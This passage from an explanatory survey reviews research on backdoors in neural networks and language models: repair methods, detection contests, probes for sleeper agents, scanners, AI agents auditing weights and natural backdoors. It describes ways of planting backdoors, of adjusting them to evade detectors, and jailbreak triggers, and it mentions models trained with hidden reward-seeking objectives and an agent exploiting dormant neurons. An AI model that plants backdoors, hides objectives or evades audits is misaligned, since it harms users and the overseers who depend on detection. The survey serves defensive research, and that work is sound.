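1. Train the suspect model to give one fixed response to two new triggers. At the same time, push the model's final internal states for the two triggers closer together.
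2. Check what has happened to any existing backdoor. In the researchers' experiments, the attacker's trigger also tended to move into this cluster and produce the new response.
3. Train the model to answer normally when the new triggers appear. Because the attacker's trigger now produces the same response, this should correct it as well.

The second step explains why the method works, but a defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger has to skip it and go straight to the third. Lin and colleagues compared Locphylax with other repairs on three language models that classified texts as positive or negative. The table gives attack success, averaged over word, phrase and whole-paragraph triggers.

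| Repair | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Neural attention distillation (NAD) | 60.1% | 55.3% | 89.3% |
| Fine-Mixing | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

NAD trains the backdoored model to imitate the internal responses of a cleaner "teacher" model, and Fine-Mixing combines the backdoored model's weights with those of a clean model. Locphylax did not reduce average clean accuracy on any of the three models. The averages for the other methods combine very different results for different triggers. On Mistral, fine-tuning reduced the one-word trigger's success rate from 90.2% to 1.6%, but the paragraph trigger still worked every time.

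Lin and colleagues report an overall attack success rate of 4.41% "across multiple benchmarks". That figure is the average of the three Locphylax results in the table, which all use the same dataset and the same way of planting the backdoor.

Huang and colleagues tested a simpler version of the idea, which doesn't push the internal states together, on tool-using agents. In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, planting a second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. In another 19% of cases, the attacker's trigger produced the defender's payload, as Lin and colleagues' explanation would predict. The original backdoor partly survived in 10% of cases and fully survived in 15%.

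The researchers then trained 40 of the models to stop producing the defender's payload. In 35 of them, this also left the attacker's backdoor with a success rate below 5%. Planting several backdoors at once initially helped the attacker, because a new backdoor erased each of them only about 36% of the time. But unlearning the new backdoor still brought the success rate of the original ones below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

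These backdoors may have been unusually easy to overwrite because the researchers had trained the agents to announce when they recognised a trigger, which gave the old and new backdoors something in common. The announcements let the researchers measure recognition separately from the harmful action, but a real attacker would have no reason to include them. Repair also restored behaviour more fully than internal processing. One repaired model responded normally to the attacker's trigger, but its middle layers still contained traces of the backdoor.

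### Inputs that work after the trigger has stopped

Abad and colleagues argue that a repair can disable the trigger but leave the backdoor usable. Their image classifiers reduce the 3,072 numbers in a small photograph to 512 internal features. Many different pixel changes therefore have the same effect on the features as the trigger, and any of them could activate the backdoor.

To find such changes, they first measured the average shift that the original trigger caused in the features. For each image, they then searched for a faint pattern that caused a similar shift and made the classifier choose the attacker's category. They tested these new triggers after two repairs, NAD and BAN. BAN fine-tunes a network while deliberately disturbing its neurons. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would choose the attacker's category 10% of the time.

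| Original trigger | Original, after BAN | New, after BAN | Original, after NAD | New, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Warping | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Overlaid picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Changing pattern | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Even after training against the new triggers, the researchers could find other triggers on CIFAR-10 that worked more than 95% of the time for three of the four backdoors.

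It is unclear how much of this success comes from the backdoor. Classifiers without one are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, and Abad and colleagues did not run their search on a clean model. An ordinary adversarial search, which ignored the backdoor's features, reached the attacker's category 97% to 99% of the time on three of the four unrepaired CIFAR-10 models. An attacker also has to calculate the new triggers separately for each image, which is less convenient than using a reusable patch.

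A good test of a repair would therefore include the same search on a clean model with the same structure. If the search succeeds much more often on the repaired model, part of the backdoor has probably survived. Because backdoors returned in the Llama experiments, researchers could also train the repaired model a little further and try the original trigger again. Such tests are easiest when researchers planted the backdoor themselves. A company that repairs a downloaded model usually cannot measure attack success, so it has to rely on how well the repair method worked on other backdoors.

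### What each repair requires

None of these repairs needs the attacker's poisoned data, but they differ in what else the defender must have.

| Repair | Needs the trigger? | Needs the payload? | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | No | No | Clean data |
| Fine-pruning | No | No | Clean data |
| Training against a known trigger | Yes | No | Correct labels |
| Training against a reconstructed trigger | No | Yes, or a short list of possibilities | Correct labels |
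| BAN | No | No | Clean data (5% of the training set in the tests) |
| NAD | No | No | Clean data and a teacher model |
| Fine-Mixing | No | No | Clean data and a clean model's weights |
| Locphylax | No | No | Clean data for the task |
| Planting and unlearning in agents | No | No | Records of agents at work |

Reconstructing a trigger is more practical for a classifier with ten categories, because the defender can try each one, than for a language model that could produce any text. The provable removal methods described earlier work without knowing the trigger or the payload, but they apply only to simple kinds of task.

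### Reasoning as a defence

A model that reasons before it answers might notice that the payload makes no sense. Corallo and colleagues tested a version of this idea in September 2026, using fixed logical rules instead of a language model's step-by-step reasoning. In one task, a neural network recognised a handwritten digit, and a separate program multiplied it by a number the attacker could not change. The attacker poisoned the training data so that a patch on the image would produce a chosen answer.

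The logic blocked answers that broke its rules, such as 13, which is not the product of any two digits. With 13 as the target, the attack never succeeded on the network with the logic, but it succeeded 59.9% of the time on an ordinary network. With 0 as the target, it succeeded 99.9% of the time on both networks, because the trigger only had to make the network classify a digit as 0.

Corallo and colleagues define a target's "reachability" as the highest success rate that the rules allow. Suppose the program adds two numbers and the attacker wants the answer 9. If the trigger makes the network classify one number as a 4, the answer is 9 only when the other number is 5, which happens about a tenth of the time. The measured success rate was 9.8%.

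In a driving task, the rules completely blocked the contradictory instruction to move forward and stop, but a false instruction to stop worked about 98% of the time with or without them. The network learned to recognise the trigger in either case, so the rules prevented some payloads without removing the backdoor. In most tasks, they also gave little protection when any wrong answer would satisfy the attacker.

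Results from language models that write out their reasoning are mixed. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) reports that poisoning only the written reasoning rarely changed the final answer, apparently because the answer did not depend much on that reasoning. But in *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), attack success on a small reasoning model rose with the length of its reasoning, reaching 87.0% above 1,500 tokens. The extra reasoning may not have caused the increase, because prompts that lead to long reasoning may differ in other ways. Still, the result gives no sign that longer reasoning protects a model.

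## Blind tests of whether planted Trojans can be found

In a blind test, an organiser plants Trojans in some models, mixes those models with clean ones and asks somebody else to pick out the ones with Trojans. The searcher doesn't know which ones they are, but the organiser does, so anyone can check the score.

A searcher is judged by its detection rate, which is the share of backdoored models it flags, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of clean models it flags. Many detectors give each model a score instead of a verdict, and contests often rank these detectors by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

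### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, is the best-known form of trigger inversion for image classifiers. It assumes that a backdoor is a shortcut into one category, so a smaller change to an image is enough to reach that category than any other. For each category *t*, it searches for a pattern *Δ* and a mask *m*, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 to 1. The altered image is

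*x′* = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*Δ*

Using clean images, the search adjusts *m* and *Δ* to minimise

loss(*f*(*x′*), *t*) + *λ*·(sum of the entries of *m*)

The first term falls as the classifier puts more of the altered images in category *t*, and the second keeps the mask small. The method adjusts *λ* during the search so that the pattern still works on about 99% of the images.

An outlier test then compares the mask sizes. Suppose a classifier has five categories whose masks have sizes 20, 80, 90, 100 and 110. The median is 90, and the distances from it are 70, 10, 0, 10 and 20, which have a median of 10. Multiplying this by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives 14.8. The smallest mask is 70/14.8 = 4.7 of these units below the median. Neural Cleanse flags anything more than 2 units below, so it would report a backdoor that targets the first category.

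The method can miss a trigger that covers the whole image, because the mask will not be small. It would probably also miss the BadNets backdoor that shifted every digit up by one, since that trigger sends different images to different categories. It is also slow, because it needs a separate search for each category. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* that inspecting a model with 250 categories takes more than eight days.

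Their own detector, HTell, takes about 13 milliseconds per model and needs no images. It feeds random numbers directly into the classifier's head, the last part of the network, which turns internal features into category scores. Planting a backdoor tends to enlarge the region of feature space that the head assigns to the target category, so unusually many of the random inputs fall in that region. On more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean image classifiers, HTell found 99.03% of the backdoors, with a false alarm rate of 2.11%. But HTell tests only the head, so it cannot detect a backdoor that leaves the head unchanged, such as Mythos's edit to the image-processing part of ShieldGemma 2.

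### Filtering the training data

A developer who has the training data can look for poisoned examples instead. Tran, Li and Madry proposed a spectral filter in 2018:

1. Train a model on the suspect data and record its internal representation of every example.
2. Within each category, subtract the average representation and find the direction along which the examples vary most.
3. Score each example by the square of its position along that direction.
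4. Remove the highest-scoring examples and train a new model.

Suppose the clean images in a category have a value of 0 along this direction, and the poisoned tenth have a value of 10. The average is 1, and each image's score is its squared distance from the average, so clean images score 1 and poisoned ones score 81. Bryant Chen and colleagues published a similar method, activation clustering, in the same year. It splits each category's representations into two groups. Any poisoned images tend to form their own group, because the network classifies them by the trigger and the others by their ordinary features.

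Both filters work only if the poisoned examples stand out inside the network. Yu and colleagues describe an attack called Adaptive-patch that varies the trigger to keep them from standing out. Neither filter helps a buyer who has only the finished model, or anyone whose model an attacker edited directly.

### Classifying models by their weights

Another approach is to collect many models labelled as clean or backdoored and train a second model to tell them apart. One team in the US TrojAI programme calculated simple statistics for each layer's weights, such as the minimum, mean, spread and largest singular values. It fed these into standard classifiers such as random forests, which combine many decision trees.

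The statistics should not depend on the order of the neurons. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, rearranges the list of weights but doesn't change what the network computes. A mean or a maximum stays the same, but a classifier given the raw list might treat the two versions as different models.

This approach is fast because it doesn't require running the suspect model. However, it needs labelled examples of similar models, and the TrojAI team found it worked less well on larger models. In a large network, many tiny changes can add up to a strong backdoor, so no single weight has to look unusual.

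### Probing internal activity

A linear probe checks a model's internal state while the model is running. The simplest kind uses the average internal state *a* on inputs where the model misbehaves and the average *b* on inputs where it doesn't. It scores a new state *h* as (*a* − *b*)·*h* and raises an alarm if the score is above some threshold.

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic tried this on the sleeper agents described earlier. They needed no triggered examples, because they obtained the direction by comparing the model's states after it answered "yes" and "no" to general questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probes predicted with an AUC above 0.99 when the model was about to misbehave. The researchers warned that their way of planting the backdoors may have made the misbehaviour unusually easy to see inside the model.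 A probe also works only once the trigger appears, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting one before purchase.

A probe may simply respond to the trigger's words. In TrojAI's final report, Reese and colleagues describe controlling for this by putting the trigger's last word into some of the clean text. They also tried sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They trained these on each layer of one clean and one backdoored question-answering model, with 16,384 features per layer. In several layers, the active features differed between the two models, but this also happened on harmless inputs, so the researchers could not link any feature to the trigger.

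### The TrojAI contests

TrojAI began in 2020 and ran a series of contests over about four years. Its testers trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with Trojans. The models ranged from tiny networks for detecting malware to language models with 9 billion weights. Contestants got some labelled models to practise on and then submitted software, which the US standards institute NIST ran offline on hidden models. They could submit about twice a day but could not examine the hidden models by hand. NIST kept a third set of models to check whether anyone had tuned a detector to the test set through repeated submissions.

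At first, the programme's scoring rule heavily penalised confident mistakes, and teams spent a lot of time adjusting their detectors' confidence. Some simply capped the probabilities. NIST later switched to AUC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

The table compares the weight statistics described above with the best trigger inversion result in the same round.

| Round | Weight statistics (AUC) | Trigger inversion (AUC) |
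|---|---|---|
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Malware detection, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially as models grew larger. Its results still varied between teams. In the image rounds of 2020 and early 2021, one team's detector had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.92, while another's fell from 0.71 to 0.61.

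Trying every possible trigger is not feasible for a language model, so the winning method in the language model rounds, BAIT, searches for the payload instead. If training has taught a model to produce a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence strongly predicts the next, even when the trigger is missing. BAIT uses this as follows:

1. Take a set of ordinary prompts and add the same token to the end of each, as if the model had begun its answer with it.
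2. See which next tokens the model considers likely, averaged over all the prompts, and continue from the most likely ones.
3. Repeat this for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Flag the model if some starting token leads to a sequence that stays highly predictable whatever the prompt.

A clean model's continuations depend much more on the question than a backdoored model's do. BAIT's developers tested it on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, and reported an average AUC of 0.98. Five older search methods they adapted for comparison averaged 0.61. In TrojAI's April 2024 round, BAIT scored a perfect 1.00, though the test set contained only twelve models.

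Those twelve models also made the searchers' task easier. Every trigger and payload was a fixed sequence of words, and the organisers included a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. This helps explain why Reese and colleagues report perfect scores but still describe large language models as an unsolved problem. They expect attackers to use triggers such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, and they consider traditional detection methods obsolete against these.

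The programme also tested whether detectors worked on models from other rounds. Testers ran each detector submitted to three of the rounds on the models from all three. One team's detector did well on the models from the December 2020 round but badly on those from the rounds before and after. Another team's entries became more general over time, and some of its final detectors did well on two rounds and reasonably well on the third. All three rounds involved classifying images, so the change from one round to another was fairly small.

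In the last year, TrojAI also asked teams to repair models without being told which were backdoored. After repair by the leading entry in late 2024, attacks on language models still succeeded 66% of the time on average. Another entry reduced the rate to 41%, but its repaired models scored 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing.

### The Trojan Detection Challenges

The NeurIPS machine learning conference hosted two more contests. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge used image classifiers, and its three tasks were detecting Trojans, identifying their triggers and target categories, and planting Trojans that detectors would miss.

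The 2023 edition used language models in which the organisers had planted many pairs of triggers and payloads. Contestants received the payloads and had to find the triggers. Entries earned points both for producing the payload and for resembling the planted triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan et al., 2024) reports that producing the payload was much easier than matching the planted triggers. The best entries recovered only about 16% of the planted triggers, roughly what contestants could get by submitting random sentences similar to the practice examples.

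Language models have so many possible inputs that a search can usually find one that produces a given sentence, whether or not anyone planted a trigger for it. Finding such an input is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. As with the repaired image classifiers, running the same search on a clean model would give a fairer comparison.

### The 2024 contest to find jailbreak triggers

Rando, Tramèr and colleagues ran a contest in 2024 with five 7-billion-parameter Llama models. As in their earlier experiments, they had poisoned the human feedback used to train each model so that adding a secret ending to a prompt made the model comply with harmful requests. Contestants knew that every model was backdoored and tried to find the endings. The organisers scored each submitted ending by how harmful a separate reward model rated the resulting answers.

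The most successful entries compared the models with one another. Each token has its own list of weights, called an embedding, and training on a trigger changes the embeddings of its tokens. All five models started from the same original but had different triggers, so the tokens whose embeddings differed most between models made a short list of good candidates to search. The best endings were almost as effective as the planted ones. A company that downloads a single model has no related models to compare it with, so it could use this method only if it had the original.

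### Testing people and their tools

Planted Trojans can also test whether a tool helps a person understand a model. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2023) put twelve Trojans into an image classifier. The triggers were small patches, changes in the style of the whole image, or natural objects.

The team first tested sixteen tools that highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier. These often failed to highlight the trigger in images that contained it. The team then tested tools that generate new images to show what the classifier responds to. People looked at the generated images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best existing tool, they were right about half the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Style triggers were the hardest to recognise. A real investigator would do worse, because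 they would not have a list that included the right answer.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) set a more open-ended task in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things users didn't want. Part of the training used invented documents about supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The behaviour needed no secret trigger, so it was not strictly a backdoor.

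Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could inspect the weights and training data succeeded, using methods such as searching the data, querying the model and examining its internal features. The fourth team, which could only query the model, failed. Having the training data gave the successful teams an advantage, and most users of a downloaded model would not have that data.

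### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for language models whose weights are available. It looks for three signatures of a backdoor:

- *Attention and certainty.* When the trigger is present, the model's attention to the trigger is almost independent of the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes much more predictable.
- *Leaked training data.* Language models memorise some of their training text, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Prompting a model with the markers that normally structure a conversation can make it repeat parts of them, sometimes including the trigger.
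- *Fuzzy triggers.* Part of the trigger, or a corrupted version of it, often works too. In some models a single token is enough.

The scanner first gets the model to produce memorised text and picks out suspicious phrases. It then scores each phrase against the three signatures and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. Users don't have to know the payload or train another model, and the memorised text makes the search much shorter. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and described its false alarm rate as low, but gave no figure in the announcement.

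Microsoft says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response and may miss other backdoors. It would probably also struggle with backdoors planted by editing weights, since a model that never trained on poisoned text can't leak any.

### AI agents as auditors

In November 2026, several teams tested whether AI agents could find such edits by inspecting the weights. *Lazare, veni foras*, which had planted backdoors by rewriting a few dormant neurons, collected 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each audited every model separately, with up to two hours per audit. The agents could study the weights and run the model, but did not have the original for comparison.

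| Auditor | Models | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Astra found more of the edits but never labeled any model clean, while Opus wrongly labeled 47 of the 114 edited models clean.

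The researchers then built a detector that takes less compute to run, using five measurements of the last feed-forward layer. Two were based on how the agents had recognised edits, and both measure whether any neurons have unusually large or small weights. The other three were based on how the attack is constructed. One, for example, measures whether a neuron pushes strongly towards one particular output token. A simple classifier that combined all five found 91.4% of the edited models in its test set, with a false alarm rate of 9.7%. These figures are for the classifier, though they are sometimes mistaken for the agents' success rate. The test set had only 35 edited and 31 clean models, so the false alarm rate comes from just three mistakes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%.

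Dabholkar and colleagues reported that an auditing agent flagged every image-reading model that their agents had backdoored, and no clean ones. The auditor could read the weights but could not run the models or see the originals. It noticed a few layers with abnormally large weights between otherwise smooth neighbours, and weights that favoured particular output words, such as "Safe". But there were only seven backdoored models, and a detector that finds two thirds of such backdoors would find all seven about 6% of the time.

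Backdoors planted through training proved harder to find. Goworek and colleagues told Astra that one of two small language models was poisoned and gave it both models' weights as plain text, with no way to run code. Astra identified the poisoned model in all 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training. When the poison was added only in extra training at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, and random guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time.

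Even the perfect score came from a misunderstanding. Astra noticed that some rarely used tokens had trained embeddings in the poisoned model but untrained ones in the clean model, and it mistook those tokens for the trigger. The tokens probably came from the payload, which was gibberish drawn from the whole vocabulary. Astra never identified the trigger or described what the backdoor did.

The team also tested LoRA adapters, small sets of added matrices that change a model's behaviour without altering its original weights. Given one backdoored and one harmless adapter, Astra chose correctly in 13 of 32 cases at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one, no better than guessing. It chose correctly in 23 of 32 cases when the bad adapter made the model lie or run a scam all the time, with no trigger.

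### Comparing an update with its description

A buyer who trusts the original model can limit the inspection to the changes in its weights. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested this with a model of 270 million weights that writes code. Its backdoor sent web requests to the wrong address. A script calculated which words the weight changes affected most and wrote a one-page summary. A language model then read the summary and a description of what the update was meant to do.

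The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones, and it correctly described the redirection in all 40. When Bulut removed the rows of the summary that showed the redirection, the reviewer flagged none of the 47. When the description said the redirection was intentional, it flagged only one. Both checks suggest the verdicts depended on the relevant evidence.

A short rule-based script that read the same summary did almost as well as the language model. The reviewer missed all 12 backdoors that changed just one character of the address and all 48 backdoored LoRA adapters.

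The adapters did contain working backdoors. Bulut also ran the original and updated models on six ordinary tasks and listed the words each update had made more likely. With this list, the same reviewer caught 41 of the 48 adapters and 46 of the 47 full updates. The tasks did not need to contain the trigger, because the payload had become slightly more likely even without it. Reviewers who refuse to run a suspect model can therefore miss useful evidence.

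### How often a flagged model is really bad

A detection rate says how many bad models a test catches. A company that has just received a warning needs to know something else, the probability that the flagged model is bad. If *p* is the share of models that are backdoored, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false alarm rate, this probability is

*p·d* / (*p·d* + (1 − *p*)·*a*)

Suppose someone has tampered with 1 in every 1,000 checkpoints on a public site, and a company scans 100,000 of them with the Lazarus classifier. It would flag about 91 of the 100 tampered checkpoints and about 9,670 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 1 in 107 flagged checkpoints would have been tampered with. The table applies the same calculation to other results from this section.

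| Test | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Flagged models that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazarus classifier | 91.4% | 9.7% | 1 in 107 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Lazarus edits | 56.1% | 1.9% | 1 in 36 |
| Bulut, full updates | 85.1% | 2.2% | 1 in 27 |
| Yu and colleagues | 99.0% | 2.1% | 1 in 22 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Lazarus edits | 72.8% | 1.0% | 1 in 14 |

The false alarm rate matters most here. Astra missed more edits than the classifier, but its warnings would be more than seven times as likely to be correct. That advantage is uncertain because it depends on one false alarm among 103 clean models.

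The Lazarus classifier's false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of its warnings to be right. Demonstrating that rate with reasonable confidence would require testing around 3,300 clean models without a false alarm. The share of tampered checkpoints is also a guess. If 1 in 10 were bad, as might be true of models from a suspicious source, about half of the classifier's warnings would be right even at its current false alarm rate.

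Detector warnings can be useful even when most are false alarms, as long as a second check takes little effort. A company could compare the flagged checkpoint with an official copy, or limit what the model can do until someone has examined it. Running a second, similar detector would help less, because the same unusual but harmless weights might set off both.

### New ways of planting a backdoor

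These tests measure how well a detector finds the kinds of backdoor that the organiser chose to plant. The Lazarus classifier is an extreme case. All 114 edited models were variants of three originals, and the researchers divided them at random between training and testing, so the test edits were very similar to the training edits. One of the classifier's five measurements is whether two sets of a neuron's weights point in the same direction, because the attack's formula makes them equal. But *Lazare, veni foras* also reports attack success of 78% to 98% on two of the models without the formula, when the researchers started from the neurons' original weights and used training alone. Edits made this way might not leave the two sets of weights pointing in the same direction.

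Several successful methods depend on traces of the payload. BAIT reconstructs a fixed sentence, Dabholkar and colleagues' auditor noticed weights that favoured the word "Safe", and Bulut's summary listed the new web address. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code has no single sentence or word to find. Microsoft says such payloads are also harder for its scanner, though it reports promising early results.

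An attacker can also choose a method after reading about the detectors. Bulut did not test attackers who knew how the summary worked, and such attackers could presumably train the model to keep the payload's words out of the summary. No efficient test can find the cryptographic backdoors described earlier, but an attacker may not need anything so elaborate. Anyone can download a published detector and keep adjusting a backdoored model until the detector no longer flags it.

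## Studies that use Trojans to reveal a model's weaknesses

Besides judging detectors in blind tests, researchers use planted Trojans to study the model itself. They test how easily a hidden rule could get into it, whether it already has similar flaws that nobody planted, and whether testing would reveal an ability that it conceals. These questions need different experiments, and a good result on one is little evidence about the others, since a model from a well-guarded pipeline, for example, can still have many natural flaws.

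### Measuring exposure to a hidden rule

The obvious defences, according to TrojAI's documentation, are to secure the training data, clean it and protect the finished model. A developer can test all three by planting a harmless Trojan in a copy of its own model:

1. Choose a payload that does no damage, such as printing a marker, and a trigger that ordinary users would never produce.
2. Insert the poison where a real attacker could, such as a public data source or a contractor's batch.
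3. Train several copies with different amounts of poison, added at different stages, and some copies with none.
4. Let the usual filters and reviewers do their work without warning them.
5. Measure attack success, leakage and clean performance, then delete the copies.

The result is the smallest dose that works, which the developer can compare with the amount an outsider could realistically insert. The tested doses have to be close together, because the attack's success rate can rise very suddenly. The retail agent that Boisvert and colleagues poisoned seemed safe after 80 poisoned examples, but the backdoor worked reliably after 100.

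The timing of the poisoning can make a test misleading in the same way. Souly and colleagues found that later clean training can gradually remove a backdoor, so a test that added poison only at the start would understate the danger from poison mixed in throughout training.

Review matters because an attacker needs every poisoned example to go unnoticed. Suppose reviewers read 1% of the data and recognise half the poisoned examples they read, which gives them a 0.5% chance of catching any given one. Their chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%, for the 100 examples in the retail experiment, and 90% for the 454 that Boisvert and colleagues used against their web agent. Published poisoning experiments mostly vary the number of poisoned examples and when they are introduced, and leave out review, so they tend to measure how vulnerable the training is rather than how vulnerable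 the whole organisation is.

A team could also plant a Trojan by editing a stored checkpoint instead of poisoning data, perhaps using dormant neurons like those that an AI agent exploited in the work behind Lazarus, and see whether anyone notices. A successful planting proves that the route is open, but a failed one is weaker evidence that it's closed, since a real attacker might write better poison or choose an easier payload.

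### Everyday objects as triggers

An attacker who can change labels may not need to add any data to plant a Trojan. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) searches two public image collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for everyday objects that could serve as triggers. For example, many photographs of guitars, motorcycles and umbrellas also show jeans. If an attacker relabels all the ones with jeans as a single target category, a model trained on them can learn to assign that category to images that contain jeans.

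To find suitable objects, the team built a graph that links each pair of objects by the number of photographs containing both. A good trigger has strong links to many other objects. The team then chose categories that often appear with the trigger but rarely with one another, because overlaps confuse the model. With this second step, clean accuracy on Open Images rose from 58% to 72%, and the trigger worked 68% of the time.

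The title is a little misleading, because the objects became triggers only after the team relabelled the images and trained new models. In models trained on the correct labels, the trigger never produced the target category. The study therefore shows how easily someone could turn a public dataset into a poisoned one. The attack was not subtle, since it poisoned a fifth of the training images and lowered clean accuracy from 79% to 72%.

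Even so, four standard defences failed. Neural Cleanse identified the target category in only 16% of the models. The spectral filter found about 65% of the poisoned images. But removing everything it flagged and retraining reduced the trigger's success by only 4% on average, apparently because the models could still learn the rule from the poisoned images it missed.

### Backdoors in clean models

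Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for flaws in models that nobody had tampered with. They downloaded 56 models: 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two that analyse computer code. They searched each model for the kinds of trigger used in 20 published attacks. In some searches they looked for a pattern and a mask, as Neural Cleanse does, and in others for a change to the whole image, such as a colour filter. They counted a trigger only if it was no larger than the planted trigger of the same kind.

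The team found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. A patch covering less than 1% of the picture made one ImageNet classifier put 93.8% of 50,000 test images in the same wrong category. In a model that rated film reviews, adding one ordinary word to a review reversed 90% of the verdicts tested.

The table gives average success rates for some of the triggers on 20 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would pick the target category 10% of the time.

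| Kind of trigger | Average success |
|---|---|
| Half of a picture from another category | 99.95% |
| Small patch | 88.3% |
| Pattern blended into the whole image | 86.4% |
| Colour filter | 68.0% |
| Slight warping | 31.5% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the attacks work, because the team tried five or six target categories per model and reported the best. The top row also fits the idea of a backdoor only loosely. Tao and colleagues require that a person would still give the image its original label, but someone looking at a picture that is half dog and half aeroplane might reasonably say "aeroplane". The patch results are more convincing. Warping hardly worked, which suggests that some planted triggers have no natural equivalent.

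The training data seem to be the main cause. The team built triggers using three CIFAR-10 classifiers and tried them on five others with different structures. Most worked more than 70% of the time, so the models had probably learned the same superficial features from the same images.

### Telling a natural shortcut from a planted one

A natural shortcut and a planted one can have the same trigger, target category and success rate. The best way to tell them apart is to try the trigger on a clean model that someone else trained for the same task. A natural trigger will often work there too, as Tao and colleagues found, but a planted patch should have very little effect on a model that wasn't trained on the poisoned data.

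This comparison fails if the second model learned from the same poisoned data, or if the attacker only strengthened an existing shortcut. The trigger that Eggen and colleagues used to make a model classify automobiles as trucks worked almost as well on a clean model. Khaddaj and colleagues showed, using correctly labelled images of cats in hats, that having the training data may not help either. In these cases, only outside evidence, such as a record of who changed the data, can show that someone planted the flaw.

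Fine-pruning and neural attention distillation, which remove some planted backdoors, hardly affected the natural ones. Tao and colleagues think this is because natural backdoors depend on features that the model also uses for its ordinary task. Retraining a classifier against patch triggers worked better, cutting the success rate of new patches from 95.0% to 26.9% while lowering accuracy from 93.1% to 91.0%. But the half-picture trigger still worked every time, so a developer would have to repair each kind of weakness separately.

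Natural backdoors also complicate detection. A scanner that finds one in a clean model has found a real weakness, but that finding would count as a false alarm in a contest to spot planted Trojans.

### Turning a model's bias to another use

*Everyone's a little bit racist* (Cerreta and Costa, October 2026) described a way to exploit a deployed model without changing it. Cerreta and Costa used a publicly available classifier that labels images "normal" or "not safe for work". They built a wrapper program that altered every photograph of a face in the same way, sent the altered image to the classifier and reinterpreted the label, so that "normal" might stand for one ethnic group and "not safe for work" for another.

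An evolutionary search produced the alterations. It began with 32 random masks, each dividing the image into regions and changing their brightness, colour, compression or shape. It kept the masks that best separated the two groups of faces, combined and mutated them, and repeated this for up to 1,000 generations. Each search took about five hours.

The best mask distinguished Black from white faces with 86% accuracy, though another run of the same search reached only 73%. Accuracy was at most 65% for distinguishing people over 25 from younger people, and at most 66% for distinguishing men from women. Guessing would give 50%. In an easier test, a classifier trained only on handwritten digits told the letters A and B apart 96% of the time without further training.

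Cerreta and Costa call this a backdoor attack, but it doesn't fit the usual definition because it doesn't alter the model, and other users get the same answers as before. It is closer to adversarial reprogramming, an earlier technique that makes a model do a new task by adding a pattern to its inputs.

It is also unclear how much of the result comes from bias in the model. The masks change brightness and colour, so they might exploit a general sensitivity to how light an image is, even if the model has learned nothing about ethnicity. Trying the same masks with a very simple brightness test would help to settle this. Cerreta and Costa also report that in 12 runs the masks always assigned white faces to "not safe for work", and suggest that this might reflect the training data. But their published scoring formula assigns each group to an answer in advance, which alone could explain the agreement.

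They describe the attack as fully black-box. However, the search concentrates on important parts of the image, which it finds with a method that normally requires access to the model's internal calculations. It also needs up to 26 million queries, which an online service could notice or limit. The idea may be more useful to developers, who could run such searches on their own models to see what else the outputs reveal.

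### Password-locked models

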